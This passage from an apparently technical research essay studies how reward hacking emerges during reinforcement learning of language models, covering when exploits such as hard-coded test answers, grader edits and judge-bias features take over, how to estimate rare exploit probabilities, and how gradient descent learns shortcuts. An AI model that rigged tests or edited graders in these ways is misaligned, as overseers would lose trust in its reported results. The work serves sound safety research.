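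The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast the median onset for eight combinations of settings for the larger one. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for forecasts based on five real runs with exactly the same settings. For one combination both errors were zero, probably because most runs never reached onset and were therefore counted as reaching it at the last step. Without that combination, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

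When two sets of five runs had identical settings, their median onsets typically differed by about a quarter. Single runs must vary more. If Prime Intellect's runs vary as much, the difference between 47 and 51 steps is too small to be meaningful, and even the one between 58 and 77 could be due to chance.

This variation doesn't explain why policies that cheated more at the start sometimes reached onset later. Part of the reason may be how Deng and colleagues count cheating. Their rate includes some failed attempts to rig the tests, so it is closer to propensity than to exposure. They also compared different policies, which can differ in how often they solve problems honestly. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits competing within the same policy, where such differences largely cancel out.

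The settings had effects that the one-logit model partly predicts:

- More attempts per prompt tended to bring onset forward. Going from 16 to 64 should double the average push behind a rare exploit, because √63 is about twice √15.
- A lower learning rate delayed onset. The combination with zero error had less than half the usual rate.
- Training on easy problems first brought onset earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems together at the end, where honest solutions offer cheating little competition.

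The simulator was then used to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. The share of honest correct solutions before onset was also slightly higher, so the delay didn't impair learning.

Cheating also spreads between problems, so a rare exploit can overtake a common one. In the hard-coding runs, the model often wrote a wrong program that happened to pass the visible examples. Explicitly storing the example answers was much rarer at the start but came to dominate, probably because it works wherever the prompt shows examples, whereas the model learns little from an accidental pass that it can use on the next problem. To estimate an exploit's exposure, we should add up its rewards over every problem where the same method works.

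### Found late or slow to spread

Wang and colleagues study discovery and growth separately in CHERRL, their set-up using the judges with artificial biases described earlier. In five of the six runs with exploitation, use of the biased feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. In the sixth, which had a bonus for dividing the response into a rigid three-part structure, use took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

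They suspected that this structure was hard for the policy to produce. When they prompted Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the structure 66% of the time and the other features 95% to 100% of the time. So an exploit can spread slowly because the policy often fails to produce it, even after training has begun to favour it.

A larger bonus sped up discovery more than growth. When certain words earned a bonus on health questions, their onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Going from 20% to 60% use then took 29, 18 and 20 steps, respectively. (The onset at step 460 on these questions was for self-praise.) For the three-part structure, a larger bonus moved the onset from step 316 to step 262 but hardly changed the time from 20% to 30% use.

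This may be because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Early on, most of the variation in a group comes from the quality of the responses, so a larger bonus stands out more. Once the bonus causes most of the variation, doubling it also doubles the standard deviation, so the normalized scores stay the same.

"Discovery" here ends well after the first reward, because Wang and colleagues placed the onset at the point where the feature appeared in about 15% to 30% of high-scoring responses and had visibly raised the reward. Much of discovery is therefore growth at low frequencies, which also takes up most of the time in the one-logit model. They had only one run for each combination of bias, task and bonus.

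### Why the timing laws disagree

Lyu and colleagues' curve of about 1/exposure doesn't fit the hidden words. It predicts 26 steps for "forgotten", 138 for "midnight" and 720 for "copper", but the actual waits were 11, 18 and 45. The true gap is even larger, because the curve predicts the time to rise five percentage points, while Prime Intellect measured the time to reach half.

Lyu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and Prime Intellect used one 100 times higher, 10⁻⁴. But in the one-logit model, a higher learning rate shortens every wait by the same factor, so it can't explain why the curve's predicted wait is too long by a factor of 2.4 for "forgotten" and 16 for "copper". To explain that, we need differences that shorten the wait more for rare exploits than for common ones.

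One possible explanation is competition. The forest stories came from a single prompt with no listed constraints, so little competed with the hidden word. Lyu and colleagues used 2,229 problems and a judge that also rewarded honest answers. The optimiser may add to this effect. Deng and colleagues used a version of Adam, a common method that divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent size. This lets a weak but consistent signal move the parameters nearly as far as a strong one. The weak signal loses much of this advantage when other rewards also affect the same parameters.

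Batch size complicates the comparison further. Doubling the number of responses per step doubles exposure, but it doesn't double the push toward the exploit, because training usually averages over the responses. Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses throughout, so they couldn't detect an effect of batch size. Prime Intellect used 128. Adjusting for this would roughly halve the curve's forecasts, which would still be far too long for the rare words.

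In Lyu and colleagues' setting, which used groups of eight, the 1/exposure law agrees reasonably well with the theory. If the judge accepts every attempt, the one-logit model predicts that a rise of five percentage points takes 5.3 times as long from a starting rate of 1% as from 4%. Their fitted curve gives 4.2 times. They also tried a formula based on exponential growth, log(1/p) divided by the exploit's advantage in acceptance rate. Its correlation with onset was 0.73, compared with −0.84 for exposure. With only 14 takeovers, this is a modest reason to prefer exposure.

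The logarithmic law is most believable for exploits that are already fairly common or face little competition, and the 1/p law for rare exploits in small groups. The constant in either law has to be estimated from runs with similar settings. Deng and colleagues' simulator gets much of its accuracy from learning from real runs on the same problems.

### Can an exploit be too rare to take over?

Prime Intellect concludes from "Tuesday" that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that any exploit with a nonzero probability will eventually spread. In several other runs, very rare exploits never spread. When Lyu and colleagues did not plant their patterns, none spread in three training runs of 300 steps. Wang and colleagues' policy left two biases unexploited, and both also involved features that were rare in their tasks.

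These findings are compatible if we account for the length of training. The unplanted patterns had a combined exposure below 0.03. Extending Lyu and colleagues' curve that far gives a wait of more than 10,000 steps, so 300 steps were too few to show whether the patterns would ever spread. Patterns can also spread from exposures below 1.92, the lowest that led to a takeover in their main runs. In their two-pattern runs, three patterns with starting exposures of 0.89 to 1.46 took hold after the first winner, and "copper" took over from an exposure of about 0.4. The lowest exposure that can spread in practice depends on the training run's length and settings, and under the 1/p law, training twice as long halves it.

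The claim is less convincing for exploits that compete with honest solutions. The bonus for "Tuesday" was added to the story's other reward, so using the word always helped. A claim of authority replaces an honest answer, so training reinforces it only while it gets more reward than the policy's other responses. If the policy learns to solve the problems before the exploit spreads, the exploit loses its advantage and further training makes it rarer.

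A rare exploit can also become less likely before the policy ever tries it. *F-GRPO* (2026) points out that a group may contain enough successes and failures to produce an update while missing a rare kind of success. The update can then lower the probability of the missing kind. A rare exploit may therefore take even longer to appear than it would have under the starting policy.

Sampling rules can exclude unlikely tokens entirely. At each step, Deng and colleagues sampled only from the set of most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. An exploit that needs a token outside that set can't earn a reward, however long training lasts, unless learning from other responses first makes the token likely enough to be included.

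## Estimating the probability of strategies too rare to sample

We need to know each exploit's probability before training makes it common to forecast which one will take over. We can estimate this by counting samples for frequent exploits, but not for ones as rare as Lyu and colleagues' unplanted patterns. For those, we can sample from a modified model that produces the rare output more often and then correct for the modification, or measure more common outputs and extrapolate.

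### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose we sample n responses and none uses a certain exploit. If the exploit has probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this gives

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an exploit doesn't appear in 10,000 responses, its rate could still be 0.03%. In a training run with half a million attempts, that would mean about 150 uses, even if training never made the exploit more common. The sample shows only that the exploit's search cost is at least 11.7 bits, and raising that bound by one bit takes twice as many samples. The 12-bit grader edit in the coding example has a 9% chance of not appearing in 10,000 attempts.

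If a strategy's probability p is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no instances of it, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Measuring a probability takes more samples than bounding it, because estimating it to within about 10% takes around 100 occurrences. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹, that means about 10¹¹ responses, according to Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

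A count of zero also makes it harder to forecast when cheating will start. Deng and colleagues' simulator starts from the log-odds of cheating, which are undefined at zero, so they replace zeros with a small positive number. In the one-logit model with plain policy gradient, choosing 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴ would make the predicted time to onset 100 times longer. Spillover from other problems should make the simulator less sensitive to this choice.

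Small samples can even rank models wrongly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 responses per request.

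### Sampling from a model that cheats more

*Importance sampling* draws responses from a *proposal*, a model that produces the rare event more often, and weights each response to undo the change. Let p(y) be the probability of response y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the proposal. Let E(y) be 1 if y uses the exploit and 0 otherwise. The exploit's probability is

P = Σ p(y)·E(y) = Σ q(y) · E(y)·p(y)/q(y),

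so we can estimate it from N responses drawn from the proposal:

P̂ = (1/N) Σ E(yᵢ)·p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every version of the exploit that the original model can.

In the coding example, suppose the proposal edits the grader in a quarter of its responses, while the original model does so in one of every 4,096, and both make all 256 versions of the edit equally likely. Each edit then has a weight of (1/4,096)/(1/4) = 1/1,024. A hundred responses from the proposal contain about 25 edits, so the estimate is about 25/(100 × 1,024), or 1 in 4,096. A hundred responses from the original model would have only a 2.4% chance of containing an edit.

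Now suppose the investigator has thought of only one version. The proposal makes that edit a quarter of the time and has a one-in-a-million chance of making one of the other 255. The familiar edit has probability 2⁻²⁰ under the original model, so its weight is 2⁻¹⁸. A hundred responses will almost certainly give an estimate of about 2⁻²⁰, which is 256 times too low. The method is still correct on average because the rare responses with an unfamiliar edit have a weight of about 243. If one appeared in a sample of a hundred, the estimate would be about 2.4, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

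Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error. If the proposal uses the exploit with probability r, the variance of the estimate, relative to P², is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

D measures how unevenly the proposal boosts the versions of the exploit, and is zero if it boosts them all equally. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 300 responses with the even proposal, 410,000 with plain sampling, and 99 million with the one-version proposal. Even so, estimates from the one-version proposal would agree closely with one another. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights aren't enough to establish that a proposal covers paths nobody has seen.

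### Borrowing another model's reasoning

EleutherAI tried importance sampling on a model that was still learning to cheat. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on one set of exploit types, saved copies along the way, and estimated how often each copy would use other types. The proposal came from a technique called *reasoning interpolation*:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model, the *donor*, on problems followed directly by exploits of the types in the test, with no reasoning in between.
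2. Let the donor reason before it answers. In about 34% of cases, it still produced a working exploit.
3. Insert the first few words of the donor's reasoning at the start of the studied model's reasoning, and let that model continue.
4. Weight each resulting exploit by the probability of the inserted words under the studied model, divided by their probability under the donor.

Because the fine-tuning doesn't train the donor's reasoning directly, that reasoning should stay fairly probable under the studied model. In the earliest copy, five-word openings from the donor led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model led to exploits 3.8% of the time but were typically trillions of times less probable under the studied model. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to exploits only 0.5% of the time. Longer openings from the donor led to exploits more often, up to 18.6%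 of the time with 100 words, but were far less probable.

The estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low at early checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was 3 in a billion and the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. That measurement rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 8,000 times the estimate. At checkpoint 44 the estimate was only 5.5 times too low, but by then the model cheated in 6.6% of attempts, often enough to measure the rate by counting. At checkpoint 76 the estimate was 1.4, though a probability cannot exceed 1.

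The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used its slope over the first few checkpoints to predict whether a model would come to use each exploit type in more than 10% of attempts. With the later of two cutoffs, the AUROC was 1.00, compared with 0.82 for openings from the Qwen donor and 0.52 for those written by Claude.

This test was small, with six positive cases and ten negative ones. It was also easy, because eight of the negatives came from models fine-tuned on other data, so the task was mostly to tell a model trained to cheat from models that weren't. EleutherAI also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because its learning curve was more predictable. In reinforcement learning, a forecast would have to identify which exploits spread within a single run.

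### The path nobody imagined

The estimates failed because most early exploits didn't begin with a plan to cheat. Most had no words such as "bypass" or "cheat" in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% lacked such words, but the first one typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning. The donor's reasoning often included a mention of the exploit within the first four words. The proposal therefore oversampled deliberate cheating and rarely sampled ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code the checker wrongly accepted.

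An investigator who builds a proposal distribution around one version of an exploit will naturally imagine an agent that notices a flaw, works out how to use it and then writes the exploit. Each of these steps lowers the path's probability, and an honest attempt that produces the same exploit by mistake may be more likely. The exploit's probability is the sum over all the paths that produce it, so a good estimate for the imagined path can be far too low for the exploit.

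Four exploit types, mostly more complicated ones, give this explanation some support. If it is right, estimates should be better for exploits that are hard to stumble into. None of the four appeared before checkpoint 25, where their estimated rate was 0.081% and their measured rate was 0.099%. But at checkpoint 44 the estimate for these types was again about five times too low. A word search can also miss deliberate cheating described in other words.

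### Better proposals

Angell and colleagues build a proposal without further training. They take the difference between a model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the model's activity as it writes. To keep the importance weights stable, they can mix this altered model with the original or switch back to the original after a certain number of tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's parameters, examples of the behaviour and a judge that can recognise it.

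They could check their estimates only against 10,000 ordinary responses per request, so their smallest figures are unconfirmed. Still, the estimates suggest that a request's wording greatly affects the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability was 5 × 10⁻¹² (about 38 bits). The most effective of 25 rewordings raised it to 1.5 × 10⁻³ (about 9 bits). An exploit's probability on one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to its probability on another with the same meaning.

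Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the event, with a penalty for departing from the original. They raise the penalty when the weights become too uneven. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, mostly with events whose true probabilities they could calculate separately, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the output. For 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 responses were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

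The savings shrank when an event could happen in more ways. When three tokens had to appear in a fixed order, the method needed up to 2,090 times fewer responses than plain sampling. When they could appear in any order, it needed up to 196 times fewer, or up to 11 times fewer after counting training. A coding exploit can probably take many more forms than three tokens in any order.

This method doesn't need examples of the event, but it needs a signal that points towards it. If the signal favours only some versions of the event, the penalty can't recover the others. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of a trained proposal, and gives more of the budget to promising partial responses. Those could be hard to identify for accidental exploits, whose beginnings look like ordinary work.

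### Extrapolating from the tail

Extrapolation doesn't require any examples of the rare event. Wu and Hilton tested it on very small language models that always output the highest-scoring token. The task was to estimate how often a random input leads to a particular token. They measured true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ using 2³² samples, then allowed each method the equivalent of only 2¹⁶ runs of the model.

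The simplest method assumes the gap between the token's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution. It barely beat guessing the same number every time. A better method splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part of each sample with the second part of every sample. 1,000 samples give a million combinations, so the method can detect an event that needs two one-in-a-thousand coincidences. It assumes the parts are independent. If the two coincidences always happened together, the true rate would be one in a thousand rather than one in a million, and if they never did, it would be zero.

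Importance sampling did better than both, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it would fail, even though we could still estimate how rare an event is without finding an example. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled number from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. We couldn't find an input that produces a given hash, but we could estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random.

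Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which would be unknown in practice. The method of recombining parts tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

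Their own method breaks a rare event into stages. If one in ten internal states passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those remaining passes each later one, the probability of passing all nine is 10⁻⁹. The method generates these states from a fitted distribution, so it relies on that distribution being right even for extreme states. It was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but recombining parts did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Someone deciding whether a training run is safe might reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side.

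Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability of a behaviour on each prompt in a small set, then forecast the highest probability in a much larger one. If Q(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k).

They fit C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the small set. As an invented example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above e⁻¹⁰ (0.0045%) and one in 1,000 has a probability above e⁻⁸ (0.034%). Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the exponent by 0.8, so one prompt in 100,000 should have a probability above e^(−5.12), or 0.6%.

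The forecasts for specific harmful outputs used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They assume that the tail has a particular shape, that new prompts come from the same source as the old ones, and that we can measure the behaviour's probability for each prompt. The fit uses only ten values, so it is also sensitive to which prompts are in the small set.

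The same calculation could help with exploits if we replaced prompts with training problems. Deng and colleagues estimate that some problems are especially likely to spread cheating to others, so a single problem where cheating is easy could matter a great deal. An average over a small set of problems could miss it.

Two follow-up papers address different weaknesses. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the behaviour. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response. Their forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but the larger set of prompts was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasts to agents and fine-tunes those agents so that their worst cases are easier to predict.

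### Exploits nobody has listed

All these methods need a way to recognise the event, though the definition can be broad. Wu and Hilton suggest asking another language model whether a program contains bugs, and EleutherAI counted programs that passed a flawed checker but failed a secure one. But if developers had a secure checker for every task, they could use it as the reward, so forecasts are most valuable where no such checker exists. A language model that judges programs can also be exploited.

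A broad definition also doesn't supply a proposal. EleutherAI's donor learned from examples of known exploits, and Angell and colleagues' altered models depend on known unsafe outputs. EleutherAI points out that someone could precisely estimate the probability of one class of exploit and still overlook a more probable class.

Plain sampling with careful review has the advantage of covering exploits nobody had thought of. If a reviewer reads 10,000 random responses and finds no exploit of any kind, the 3/n bound applies to all exploits together. But the reviewer has to recognise an unfamiliar exploit on sight, and automated labelling may miss it. In Deng and colleagues' data, a program that passed the full tests through an unforeseen exploit would probably count as correct.

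A list of exploits also reflects the prior of whoever wrote it. Designers are likely to leave out an exploit that takes 12 bits to find under the agent's prior but 20 under their own. The missing exploits will therefore tend to be the ones whose probability the designers would have underestimated most.

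## Where gradient descent departs from search by enumeration

If networks learned by trying strategies in order of search cost, they would find the ones with short descriptions first. We can test this on tasks where a network learns a rule from labelled examples, because we can count the bits in the rule. Several of these tasks use *parity*, which is whether a set of binary digits contains an even or an odd number of 1s.

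| What the network has to learn | Bits to describe it | Result of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 50 input bits | A few | No better than guessing, with ordinary starting weights |
| Parity of 3 unknown bits out of 50 | 14.3 | Learned after a long period with no visible progress |
| 1,000 random yes-or-no labels | 1,000 | Learned quickly |

Checking a candidate is quick in every case, so search cost depends on the number of bits. Yet gradient descent fails on the first task and solves the last one easily.

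### A short rule that gives almost no signal

If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of a set is the product of its bits, so flipping any one of them flips the parity. If the set has 50 bits, someone who sees 49 of them can still only guess. A rule that uses the wrong set is right half the time, even if the set is wrong by a single bit, so its accuracy doesn't show how close the set is to the correct one.

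Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the gradient. With squared error, the slope for one parameter is the average over inputs x of

(f(x) − h(x)) · g(x).

Here f is the network's output, h is the correct answer, and g is how fast the output changes with that parameter. The correct answers affect the slope only through the average of h(x)g(x), which is their correlation with g. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular directions, and g can't point strongly in many of them at once. Its squared correlations with all 2ᵈ parities of d bits add up to at most the average of g². If we pick one parity at random, the part of the gradient that depends on our choice therefore has a variance of at most

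G²/2ᵈ,

where G² is the average of g² summed over all parameters. With 50 bits, the informative part of the gradient is typically no more than G/2²⁵, or about a 33-millionth of G. To detect it among the random differences between examples, we would need around 2⁵⁰ examples, or 10¹⁵. In the researchers' experiments, training made no progress at about 30 bits, although the network was wide enough to represent any parity. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this type of analysis to collections of functions that are only "almost pairwise independent".

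This doesn't yet contradict search cost. A parity picked at random from 2⁵⁰ takes 50 bits to describe, so enumeration would also fail. The parity of all 50 bits has a much shorter description, and a theorem about the average of 2⁵⁰ functions allows exceptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a parity fixed in advance isn't hard, and that a suitable recurrent network can learn the full one. Such a network processes the bits one at a time, so it only has to store whether the number of 1s so far is even. Even for random parities, small gradients don't prove that learning will fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual inputs, and *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) suggests that carefully chosen starting weights might be enough.

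*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that how quickly gradient descent teaches a two-layer ReLU network the full parity depends on the network's starting weights. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If every first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of bits. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, as they often are in practice, it grows exponentially. The proof of the exponential result assumes a particular loss function and slightly noisy gradients.

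A single neuron shows why weights of ±1 help. Suppose m of the 50 inputs have the opposite sign to their weights. The weighted sum is then 50 − 2m, which determines m, and whether m is even or odd gives the parity of the input (up to a sign that depends only on the weights). Every neuron's sum therefore contains this information before training begins. With normally distributed weights, the sum does not determine m.

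In experiments with 50 bits and a four-layer network, accuracy after training fell as the researchers added more noise to the ±1 starting weights. Starting weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 didn't work at all. The rule, the data and the architecture were the same throughout, so a description length based on these alone would not reflect the difference.

### Three bits out of fifty

There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50. A program that listed them and tested each on 30 or so examples would find the right one after about 9,800 candidates on average.

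Networks can learn this type of rule too. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of up to 30, and also showed training curves for 3 out of 50. Every combination of settings in the main tests had at least one learning rate at which the network solved the problem within 100,000 steps in a fifth or more of the trials. In most cases the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

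Several findings contradict the idea that training is random guessing that eventually gets lucky, although it looks that way from the outside. A random search is more likely to end on the first attempt than on any given later one, yet none of a million training runs finished early. Runs that started from the same weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Widening the network should speed up random guessing in proportion, because more neurons would mean more guesses at once, but the actual gains levelled off.

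Barak and colleagues explain the plateau with a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. If the parity involves k bits, the gradient for a relevant bit's weight is a correlation between the neuron's on-off switch and a product of k − 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit's weight, it is a correlation with a product of k + 1 bits, which is smaller. With four relevant bits out of 51, the first correlation is about 16 times the second. They call this difference a *Fourier gap*. It makes the relevant weights grow faster than the irrelevant ones from the beginning, while the error stays at 50% because the network can't yet combine the bits correctly.

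Training time grows roughly as a power of the number of inputs, with a larger exponent when more bits are relevant, as it would for enumeration. Search cost is therefore a reasonable guide to how hard these parities are, but not to how the network learns them. Someone who estimated the network's prior by counting correct outputs would see no change for most of the run, even as the weights moved steadily towards the solution.

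### When a longer rule is easier

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on four unknown bits:

z₁z₂z₃z₄

and

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The second is called a *staircase*, and it takes longer to describe than the single product. There are 230,300 ways to choose four inputs out of 50, so specifying one choice takes 17.8 bits. The staircase also depends on the order of the four, which brings the total to 22.4 bits. But gradient descent learns the staircase in about d steps and the single product in about d³, where d is the number of inputs. For 50 inputs, leaving out constants, that is 50 steps compared with 125,000.

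The staircase is easier because z₁ correlates with the target by itself. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easier to pick out, and the later terms do the same for z₃ and z₄. With the single product, the network has to find all four bits at once from a gradient signal of about d^(−3/2), or 1/354 for 50 inputs. The intermediate terms help much as partial rewards help an agent that searches by sampling.

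Abbe and colleagues measure this with the *leap* of a target. We put its terms in some order and count how many new bits each one introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts, in whichever order makes it smallest. For example,

z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇

introduces one new bit, then two, then four, so its leap is 4. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 4. The researchers conjecture that a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps, or d steps if L is 1. They prove this for some targets, using a two-layer network and a modified training procedure. They also simulated ordinary training on a target with 100 inputs and four terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each new one.

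Newer work applies the idea to other targets. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), a network learns to reproduce the sum of two neurons. The direction halfway between the two has a leap of 1, while the direction that separates them has a leap of 2 and gives a weaker signal. The network therefore learns what the neurons have in common before it learns how they differ. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) defines a broader family of hierarchical staircases, which includes targets with small leaps as long as each new term builds on only a few earlier ones.

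Leap depends on how the parts of a target fit together, so it can't be determined from the target's total length. Adding a term can make a target longer but much faster to learn.

### A thousand labels at once

Random labels are a more extreme case, because there is no rule to find. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports experiments that replaced the labels in standard image collections with random ones. One collection, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a random set of labels takes about 166,000 bits to describe. The networks still learned the labels perfectly, with the same settings as for the true labels, and converged quickly once they began to fit. On new images they were wrong 90% of the time, as expected from guessing.

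With 1,000 yes-or-no labels, a searcher that proposes complete sets and learns only whether a whole set is correct has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities to try. A gradient step instead uses the errors on all the examples together. If eᵢ is the network's error on example i, a small step with squared error changes the error on example j by about

−η · Σ Kᵢⱼ eᵢ,

where the sum is over all examples i. Kᵢⱼ measures how much an adjustment that helps example i also changes the output for example j. Suppose the examples don't interfere with each other, so that Kᵢⱼ is 1 for an example with itself and 0 for any other pair. Each error then shrinks by a factor of 1 − η per step. With η = 0.1, every error falls below 1% of its starting size in 44 steps, whether there are ten labels or a thousand.

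A network with many more parameters than examples can come fairly close to this, because it has enough freedom to adjust its output for one example without much affecting the rest. Real examples do interfere with one another, which slows learning. In the same experiments, networks began to converge sooner on images made of random pixels than on real images with random labels. The labels were no easier to describe, but random images probably have less in common, so fitting one disturbs the others less.

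Much of the advantage over guessing comes from getting feedback on each label separately. Guessing with the same feedback would take at most two tries per label, or 2,000 in total. The gradient also gives the direction in which to change each output, and training adjusts all the outputs at once. A pass-or-fail reward for a whole response gives much less feedback, so the ease of fitting random labels doesn't undermine the earlier estimates of how long discovery takes.

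*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the functions these networks can learn don't form a simple class, even though the networks generalise well on real data. That leaves open whether networks tend to learn simple functions when several fit the data.

### Large features beat reliable ones

Real data often contain several features that predict the correct label, and a network may rely on some and ignore others. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two features. The "core" feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" did so less often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant.

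Networks used the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and if it was available enough, they used it more than the core feature, even though the core feature was more reliable. With a shortcut that was 85% reliable and 64 times as large as the core feature, this bias increased with network depth. Linear networks had hardly any bias.

Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for very wide two-layer networks. Let a be the size of a feature and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

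a · μ.

A feature that is 90% reliable has μ = 1.28, and one that is 85% reliable has μ = 1.04. According to the rule, the less reliable feature wins once it is more than 1.24 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact threshold is less trustworthy than the trade-off between reliability and size.

A short program could use either feature by checking whether it is positive or negative, and making the feature 64 times smaller would not change the program's length. Description length therefore does not reflect a change in scale that can reverse which feature a network prefers.

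The researchers found similar effects in images. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class, an image network favoured the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less reliable. In photographs of birds, networks relied too much on the background. Covering part of the background or removing its colour helped them classify birds whose background was misleading. To a person sorting birds, the bird is the obvious thing to look at, but the background takes up more of the picture.

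### How one feature hides another

A feature that a network learns early can also keep it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation*, after finding that frequent features slowed the learning of less frequent ones.

It happens because training pays less attention to examples that the network already gets right. In classification, the usual loss for an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the *margin*, or how strongly the output favours the correct answer. The example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

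1/(1 + eᵐ).

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once one feature has pushed an example's margin to 5, that example provides about 75 times less signal for learning any other feature.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with two curved groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. After a small shift let a straight line separate them, the network used almost only horizontal position. Training for longer, changing the architecture and adding common forms of regularisation didn't bring the curved boundary back.

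The paper defines feature 1 as starving feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger weakens the trained network's response to feature 2. It proves that this occurs with two coupled features of unequal strength, in a simplified model of a very wide network. To remedy this, it proposes *spectral decoupling*, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the margins from growing too large, so examples keep providing a signal. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary again.

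An alternative that seems obvious can therefore be missing from a network's behaviour even if the network would have learned that alternative easily in isolation. Its absence doesn't show that its search cost was high. Similarly, if every attempt in a GRPO group passes by hard-coding the answers, nothing pushes the model towards solving the problem.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) track how a network learns two competing features during training. The correct label depends on whether two particular bits are equal (an XOR relation). A third bit, the shortcut, agrees with the label except in a share λ of the examples. With 100 inputs, it takes 6.6 bits of information to specify the shortcut and 12.3 to specify the pair, so if search cost determines the order, the network will learn the shortcut first.

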